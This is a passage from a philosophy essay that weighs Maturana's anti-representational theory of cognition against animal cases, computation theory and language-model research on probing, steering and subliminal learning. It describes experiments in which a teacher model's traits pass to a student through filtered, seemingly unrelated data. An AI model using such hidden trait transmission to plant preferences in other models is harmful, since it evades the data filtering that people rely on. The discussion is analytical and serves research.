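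A frog that could learn from its misses would be a better candidate for having representations, because the error would then make a difference inside the animal. *Roger Sperry, the maverick brain scientist who was haunted by psyche* repeats Sperry's finding that training does not correct the inversion. But *The Impact of Ecological Niche on Adaptive Flexibility of Sensory Circuitry* reports that Sperry did not realize frogs can eventually correct the wiring between eye and brain, and so their aim. Maturana could describe that correction as renewed coupling, but he would still have to explain how misses in particular, rather than just any disturbance, drive the change in the right direction.

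### A structure that matches the medium

In 1978 Maturana made a concession that could give much of this away. He wrote that interactions select in an organism a structure that matches, or "is homomorphic to", the structure of its medium. In mathematics, a homomorphism is a mapping that preserves relations while it may discard detail. If *T* takes the medium one step forward, *S* takes the organism one step forward, and *h* assigns to each state of the medium a state of the organism, then the mapping preserves the dynamics when

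*h*(*T*(*b*)) = *S*(*h*(*b*)) for every state *b* of the medium.

Shore crabs are an example. The sea passes through high, falling, low and rising water, in all kinds of weather, and the crab has an internal rhythm with corresponding phases. Let *h* assign each state of the sea the phase that matches its tide, ignoring the weather. We get the same phase whether we let the sea advance and then apply *h*, or apply *h* first and then let the rhythm advance. Crabs in a tank without tides still become active around the times of high water for several days.

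Theorists of structural representation hold that some internal states represent their targets because they resemble them in structure, as a map resembles a coastline. Resemblance alone is not enough, since a key matches its lock without representing it, and a coastline resembles its map without representing it. The philosopher Paweł Gładziejewski, in *Predictive Coding and Representationalism* (2016), therefore adds that the resemblance must guide action and that the system must be able to use the state when the target is absent and detect its own errors.

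Maturana's organisms meet the second demand as well as the first, because he says that their effectiveness "depends exclusively on the unique correspondence" between their structure and the medium's. The crab in the tank at least suggests that they meet the third. In *Biology of Cognition*, Maturana had even written that the circular organization of a living system implies a prediction that an interaction of a kind that has occurred will occur again, and he called living systems "inferential systems" for this reason.

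Maturana argues in defence that history does not operate in the present. The sea explains how the crab came to have its rhythm, but only cells and molecules maintain that rhythm in the tank. This is a good reply to the claim that past tides act on the crab now, but it works less well against structural representation, because Maturana himself explains adequate behaviour by a match that holds in the present.

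In *Anticipation and Structural Coupling*, Soto-Astorga and Letelier compare Maturana with the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen. Rosen defined an anticipatory system as one that contains a model of itself or its environment and changes its state now according to what the model predicts. The model must satisfy the equation above and run faster than the thing it models. Soto-Astorga and Letelier identify this model with the organism's signalling and regulatory network. Signals inside cells take milliseconds to seconds and gene regulation takes minutes, whereas the relevant regularities outside the organism change over minutes to hours or longer. They argue that structural coupling is the history that brings the network into line with its medium.

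They also correct Rosen, who treated the environment as independent of the organism. An organism's actions help make the conditions it will meet. Early photosynthetic bacteria filled the air with oxygen, which was poisonous to most life of the time, and later organisms came to depend on it. Soto-Astorga and Letelier write the loop as

*s*(*t* + *h*) = *σ*(*μ*(*π*(*s*(*t*)), *m*(*t*))).

Here *h* is a stretch of time, *s* is the sensed state and *m* is the medium. The network selects an action *π*, the action changes the medium through *μ*, and the senses register the result through *σ*. Coupling succeeds when this loop settles into stable recurring patterns, so that the organism's actions help produce a world in which its model works.

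Soto-Astorga and Letelier nevertheless say that the model is "not really internal in the representational sense", because the organization and dynamics of the whole system embody it. This reason is weak, since the weights of a connectionist network are also distributed and physical, and connectionists call the resulting states representations. Their point about joint production is better, but it applies only in some cases, such as that of bacteria, which helped to make the oxygen, and not that of crabs, which don't make the tide. Their timing argument also needs more support, since a process can be fast without being about the future. They admit that a falling rock's present state already entails its later ones, and say that the difference lies in the network's choice of which action to begin. If that choice depends on a state that corresponds to coming conditions, and succeeds because of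 the correspondence, the state meets almost all of a structural representationalist's requirements. The remaining requirement is that the organism detect its own errors, which structural coupling alone does not guarantee.

### Computation without representation

Fodor's slogan was that there is no computation without representation. If he was right, Maturana's rejection of representation also rules out computation. In a second paper, *Why post-cognitivism does not (necessarily) entail anti-computationalism* (2017), Villalobos and Dewhurst argue that Maturana's followers reject computation only because they have conflated it with representation.

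They rely on mechanistic accounts of computation. Dewhurst explains elsewhere that, in these accounts, a computer manipulates strings of digits, and two digits are of the same type if a given kind of processor treats them in the same way. This definition makes no reference to what the digits represent. For example, a gate might output a high voltage only when both input voltages are high. An engineer who reads "high" as 1 has an AND gate. If she reads "high" as 0, the same device is an OR gate, because the output is 0 only when both inputs are 0. The device behaves the same way whichever reading she uses, and would do so even if nobody interpreted the voltages.

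Villalobos and Dewhurst then apply Maturana's own criteria to a physical Turing machine, the standard model of a computer. The machine's head reads a mark on a tape. Depending on its internal state, the machine may then rewrite the mark, move along the tape and change state. Following Andrew Wells, they treat the tape as the machine's environment. What the head reads depends on what the machine has written and where it has moved, so the circuit closes through the tape, as the thermostat's closes through the air. A machine that read one tape and wrote on another would have an open circuit.

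The machine is also structure-determined. A mark too faint for the head triggers nothing. A 0 may lead one machine to write 1 and move up, and another to leave the mark alone and move down. The "instructions" on a universal machine's tape lead it to imitate another Turing machine, but they would not have that effect on a machine built differently. Maturana would have had little objection to this step, since he used a tape recorder to illustrate structural determinism. Closure and structural determinism therefore cannot show that brains do not compute. *Autopoiesis meets mechanistic computation* supports the compatibility with a different argument, which analyses an AND gate in the Game of Life and identifies units as autopoietic, computational or both.

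Bishop and Nasuto object that mechanistic accounts still depend on an observer, who must decide which physical states to distinguish, where the system ends and how to map its states onto a computation. For example, a logic gate's voltages do not determine whether it computes AND or OR. But the engineer who chooses between them only relabels behaviour that the gate has anyway. Bishop and Nasuto mainly argue against the idea that computation is sufficient for consciousness, which Villalobos and Dewhurst do not defend.

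Casper and Artese (2020), in *Maintaining coherence in the situated cognition debate*, reply more directly. They point out that a computation that is not intrinsically representational may still involve representations, so each case needs its own argument. Mechanists also explain a system by dividing it into parts and assigning each a function, whereas enactivists, the successors of Varela and Maturana, study the continuous coupling of brain, body and surroundings. Casper and Artese concede that combining the two approaches is plausible for Maturana and Varela's early work, which was openly mechanistic, and this concession matters more for Maturana's own position than their objections do.

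Thought about things that are absent or do not exist is particularly awkward for Villalobos and Dewhurst, who keep computation but drop representational content. Conventional computationalists explain such thought by saying that something in the head stands in for the missing thing. Without content, a theory needs another explanation. Maturana's followers usually look to language and social practice, which may explain how a person plans next year's holiday. It is harder to see how these explain the behaviour of a nutcracker, a bird that buries thousands of seeds in autumn and digs many of them up months later. Maturana would say that burying the seeds changed the bird's structure, and that the changed structure now takes it to the right places. A representationalist would agree, but ask what about the change makes them the right places.

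## What the dispute means for computers, robots and language models

Maturana applied his account to machines as well as animals. In *Metadesign* (1997), he wrote that organisms and robots are both structure-determined systems and that both fit their surroundings. He called living things machines too, but molecular ones that produce themselves. In his view, a robot differs from an organism mainly in how the fit came about. An engineer designs the robot and its workplace to suit each other, whereas organisms and their surroundings have changed together over many generations. He wavered over how much self-production, or autopoiesis, matters. He wrote in one sentence that history makes the difference "and not" autopoiesis, and in the next that the difference is "not only" the lack of it.

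He concluded from this that if people built a robot that behaved exactly as they do, with emotions, self-consciousness and rational thought, it would still be a robot, because its body would have a different history. He thought such robots were possible and feared that they might replace us.

### What Maturana said about computers

Maturana said most about machines in an interview with Ignacio Muñoz-Cristi, who worked with him as a teacher, consultant and editor. The interview took place in about 2006 or 2007 but was first published in November 2025, in English, four years after Maturana's death. Muñoz-Cristi's *Antroporrobótica, robótica de décima geração e habitar humano* (2026) is a Portuguese version with a new introduction. It describes the interview as the only published document in which Maturana discussed robotics in much detail. He had sketched a robot with the biologist Jorge Mpodozis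 in 1980, but the sketch burned in a fire at the University of Chile in 2006, so what we know of his views on robot design comes largely from this one edited interview.

Maturana rejected classical AI's information-processing picture as an account of living things, and he did not think it described the inner workings of computers either. People sometimes miss this second point and summarize him as saying that computers process information and brains do not. He told Muñoz-Cristi that when we "program" a computer, we change the relations between its components, and the components then do other things. He added that the computer is not essentially different from the kind of network he had in mind, and that engineers think of it as a program because they design it. His 1978 argument covered everything science can study, so he could not have exempted computers without giving it up.

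One passage in the interview does support the common summary. Maturana says that digital machines work with discrete states defined in advance, while nervous systems work with continuous relations that modulate one another. He says a digital system can simulate these relations but does not produce them. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his theory. If a digital chip simulates a network of oscillators and its output drives a robot's motors, the robot really moves, and its movements change what its sensors detect next. This is the loop of sensing and acting that he says a nervous system generates.

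Maturana imagined a robot with sensors, motors and a closed network of elements whose relations change as the robot interacts. He suggested non-linear oscillators for the elements. Two such robots might begin by moving objects around a room and come to coordinate their movements. With enough plasticity, they would eventually coordinate their coordinations, which is how Maturana defined language. Muñoz-Cristi remarked that the robots would have to go to school, and Maturana agreed.

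Muñoz-Cristi also asked about a computer that talked with people on the internet every night. Maturana replied that the computer and the people would come to coordinate with each other, but the question would really arise once they coordinated around things they do. He preferred to think about robots because they move independently.

The journal published commentaries alongside the interview. *The Easy Problem of Conscious, Emotioning-Languaging Robots* (Villalobos and Cea, 2025) objects that such robots might be what the philosopher David Chalmers calls "zombies", which act as if they were conscious but have no experience. Maturana treated emotions as kinds of relational behaviour, so his robots would have emotions by definition, whether or not they felt anything. *Humberto Maturana's Anthroporobotics* (Magro, van Stralen and Cabral Filho, 2025) compares his ideas with the machines of the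 British cyberneticist Gordon Pask, which it describes as non-representational. Pask's Musicolour of the 1950s played coloured lights in response to a musician and stopped responding to a passage that the musician repeated too often, so the effect of the same notes depended on what had been played before.

Musicolour existed, whereas Maturana left no working robot and no detailed plan for one. This gives some force to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's criticism in *Maturana's autopoietic hermeneutics versus Turing's causal methodology for explaining cognition*. Harnad calls autopoiesis an extremely vague metaphor and says that using it in place of robotic modelling would yield interpretation instead of causal explanation. Maturana's remark that language "simply happens" once the network is plastic enough is open to this criticism, because it doesn't specify how much plasticity is enough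 or what an engineer should change if the robots never start to talk.

### Winograd and Flores against symbolic AI

Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores introduced computer scientists to Maturana's work in *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986). Winograd had written SHRDLU, a well-known program that carried out typed English commands about toy blocks. Flores had been a minister in Salvador Allende's government in Chile.

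SHRDLU used symbols for blocks, colours and positions. Winograd and Flores argued that such a program works only with the objects and properties its programmer chose beforehand, and cannot take into account anything else that turns out to matter. They thought people cope better because their skill comes from a history of structural coupling, not from a list of facts. They concluded that designers should stop trying to build machines that understand language and instead build tools that help people coordinate. Flores later sold one such tool, an office program called The Coordinator, which sorted messages into categories such as requests and promises.

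Their objection works best against symbols that a programmer writes by hand. Nobody specifies in advance which features of the world a large neural network will track. Engineers design the training procedure, but the network's connection strengths result from an enormous number of small changes. A piece of text triggers each change, whose size and direction depend on the strengths at that moment. Such a network has both a design and a history, so it fits neither side of the contrast in "Metadesign".

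### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Maturana died before chatbots built on large language models came into wide use, so applying his ideas to them goes beyond what he wrote. His claim about triggering is fairly easy to apply to prompts. Two models may answer the same prompt differently because the models themselves differ. Riegler, in *The paradox of autonomy*, had already argued that structural determinism casts doubt on conventional ways of interacting with autonomous robots. Maturana's claim is harder to apply to training, because the data is supposed to shape the model.

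In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave a language model, the "teacher", a trait such as a preference for owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait, then trained a "student" model on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it chose owls more often than before. The effect appeared when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when they came from different ones, such as GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model.

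The same numbers produce a preference for owls in one network and no such change in another. This looks like a demonstration of Maturana's thesis, because the numbers alone do not specify the result. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, have since shown that the contrast is one of degree. They compared students of biased teachers with control students, whose number lists came from an unbiased model, and counted the runs in which a student favoured the teacher's animal more than any control did. The Pythia and OLMo models in their study are small language models whose training researchers can inspect.

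| What teacher and student had in common | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

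The last column leaves out the runs that failed to beat the controls, so it makes the weaker pairings look stronger than they were. Even so, some transfer occurs between models with nothing obvious in common, and far more occurs between copies of one model. Tang and colleagues also found that some versions of a model taught well but learned poorly, and others the reverse. Swapping teacher and student could greatly change the size of the effect. These results fit Maturana's insistence that a system's present structure determines how it changes.

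Training one language model on another's answers also looks like information transfer. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a model to count letters in lists of words, then had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions. They filtered out anything about letters or spelling. A copy of the original model counted correctly 27.3% of the time before training on these answers and 44.1% afterwards. A control copy, trained on the original model's own answers to the same instructions, scored 26.6%. If a coin toss decided which set of answers a copy learned from, the copy's accuracy afterwards would show the result, because the two scores are so far apart. The accuracy would therefore carry very nearly one bit of Shannon information about the toss.

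Another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues makes it hard to argue, in Maturana's defence, that the copy already had some ability to count and the text merely triggered more of it. They set the 420 parameters of a tiny neural network at random, so that it turned any four whole numbers into four others by an arbitrary rule. A teacher model needed 50,000 examples to learn the rule. The teacher then continued word lists and answered ordinary instructions without using any digits. The student learned from this text and from the probabilities the teacher gave to its 32 most likely next tokens (words or pieces of words).

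On new inputs, the student's answers accounted for 38% of the variation in the rule's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a straight-line formula that the researchers fitted directly to examples of the rule. The rule was random, so the student's structure cannot have contained it beforehand. A student that saw only the tokens the teacher produced learned to answer with four numbers, but not which numbers, so the first student's success depended on a signal richer than those tokens.

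Even this result doesn't refute Maturana's definition of "instructive", since the student had to be a copy of the teacher's base model for the training to work as it did. But the radio-controlled clocks also depended on their receivers, and the origin of the student's new ability is especially clear because the arbitrary rule was first in the teacher, then partly in the student, and only the teacher's outputs connected them.

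Tang and colleagues studied how a biased teacher model's preference for an animal transfers through lists of numbers. They counted how often the teacher began its answers with each number, then made new lists by drawing numbers at random in the same proportions. These lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia models, depending on the animal and the model, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. Part of the signal can therefore be just a slight excess of certain numbers. An excess of 7s is connected with owls only through the way a particular network links numbers and animals, as Maturana would have expected.

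An observer can also misdescribe what the student has received. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 colours and found that students often became more likely to name colours related to the teacher's favourite. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that the usual tests cannot tell whether a student has acquired the teacher's preference or only the concept of the thing preferred. A student that says "owl" more often may have acquired only the concept of owls, without a preference for them.

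### Reading a network and then changing it

These experiments leave open whether anything inside a network represents owls. Researchers study this with a probe, a small separate program that learns to predict some fact from a network's internal activity. If a probe can predict from that activity whether a text is in French, the activity carries information about the text's language.

The network may still not use that information, just as the two-state machine B need not contain the second cell that recovers its input. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) warns that probing can reveal information in a network without showing what role it plays in what the network writes. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) reports that internal representations become readable before they become causal. When a successful probe is the only evidence, Maturana's reply that the label belongs to the researcher is a good one.

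Researchers therefore go on to intervene. Suppose that a layer's state consists of two numbers, (3, 4), and that the first varies with the language of the text. Steering adds something to the first number, giving perhaps (5, 4). Ablation resets it to its average, say 1, and leaves the other alone, giving (1, 4). Real states contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the relevant direction usually runs across many of them. If *h* is the state, *μ* the average state and *d* a direction of length 1, ablation replaces *h* with

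*h* − ((*h* − *μ*) · *d*) *d*.

*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) uses both operations. As a control, it also makes changes of the same size in random directions, because any large change might disrupt a network. If only the chosen direction changes the language of the output, the network depends on that direction in particular.

The best-known early case is Othello-GPT. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. Their probes could identify from its internal activity which squares held black or white discs. When the researchers altered that activity so that the probe indicated a different disc, the network's predicted moves changed to match the altered board. A representationalist will say that the network kept track of the board and used the result to choose moves.

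A follower of Maturana will answer that the board exists only for the researchers, who know Othello. But although people supplied the labels for that activity, the network's structure determined which labels fitted. Li's team found that simple linear probes did badly at separating black discs from white. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that such probes worked well when the labels were "mine" for the discs of the player about to move and "theirs" for the opponent's.

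*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) extended this kind of work to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model made by Anthropic. The company's researchers built a more legible approximation of the model out of "features", patterns of activity that they could label by looking at the texts that activated them. They then traced how the features affected one another. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active as an intermediate step before the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They found a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

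People also chose the label "Texas", but the swap could have shown that it was wrong. If the features had stood for cowboys or long words, people would have had no reason to expect the model to give the capital of California after the swap. The intervention weakens the claim that the content is only in the researcher's description, but it doesn't show exactly what the content is. The features might be about the state of Texas or just the way people write about it, much as the frog's response might be about flies or small moving things.

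Subliminal learning has allowed a thorough test because researchers could intervene in both teacher and student. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) instructed a teacher model to love a certain animal and measured the average change in its internal activity, which they called the teacher's vector. Training a student model on numbers the teacher wrote shifted the student's activity in nearly the same direction. Adding this shift to an untrained copy of the model gave the copy the preference, and undoing it in the student removed more than half of the preference. When the researchers removed the teacher's vector while the teacher was writing the numbers, the numbers passed on almost none of the preference.

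This is good evidence that one direction produces much of the model's preference, though some of it evidently comes from elsewhere. The representationalist can say that the direction makes the model talk about cats, for example, because it stands for a liking for cats. The label came from the instruction that the researchers wrote, but they could test it by adding and removing the direction, so it is more than an observer's habit of description.

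Another result from Blank and colleagues favours Maturana. They also steered teachers in random directions with no identifiable meaning. Students picked up these directions too, but acquired no recognizable trait. Training can therefore pass on a structural change whether or not the change represents anything, and a direction is a preference only if the rest of the network responds to it in the right way. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) supports this with a preliminary finding that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer behaviour. *Represented but misread* (2026) adds that post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant, changes how models read out what they represent. A state's content seems to depend on how later parts of the network use it, and most representationalists would accept that.

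Interventions can also test for the kind of match that structural representation requires. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) studied how a model encodes the release years of songs, films and books. Using a probe, the researchers found a continuous curve of internal states, with each point corresponding to a year. Adding the vector for a chosen year made the model more likely to give a date near it, though how well this worked depended heavily on the year. The researchers predicted the effect of each change from the chosen year's place on the curve, so they relied on how the states are arranged and not just on a label for one of them.

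### Good predictions without a coherent world model

Some networks predict well but fail tests of this sort. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' positions accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the forces acting on the planets, which should have been easy if it had learned something like Newton's law of gravity. The formulas that best described its outputs were nonsensical, and they differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

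Maturana's followers can welcome this result. Training left the network with a structure that produces adequate predictions, and an observer who credited it with knowing Newton's law would have been projecting physics onto it. The same group had earlier trained a network on taxi routes through Manhattan. That network gave nearly perfect directions, but the street map implied by its answers contained streets that do not exist, and its performance fell sharply when the researchers forced detours. In Maturana's terms, the detours changed the medium in which the network's structure had formed.

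But the planet network's failure also counts against the reply that researchers always supply the representation. If they did, they could have found Newton's law in that network as easily as Li's team found a board in Othello-GPT. The network may still represent other things, such as positions and speeds, since a test for one representation cannot rule out others. As with the pilot's badly set altimeter, we can explain why the taxi network went wrong at a closed street, and predict where it will go wrong next, only by comparing its internal states with the real streets of Manhattan.
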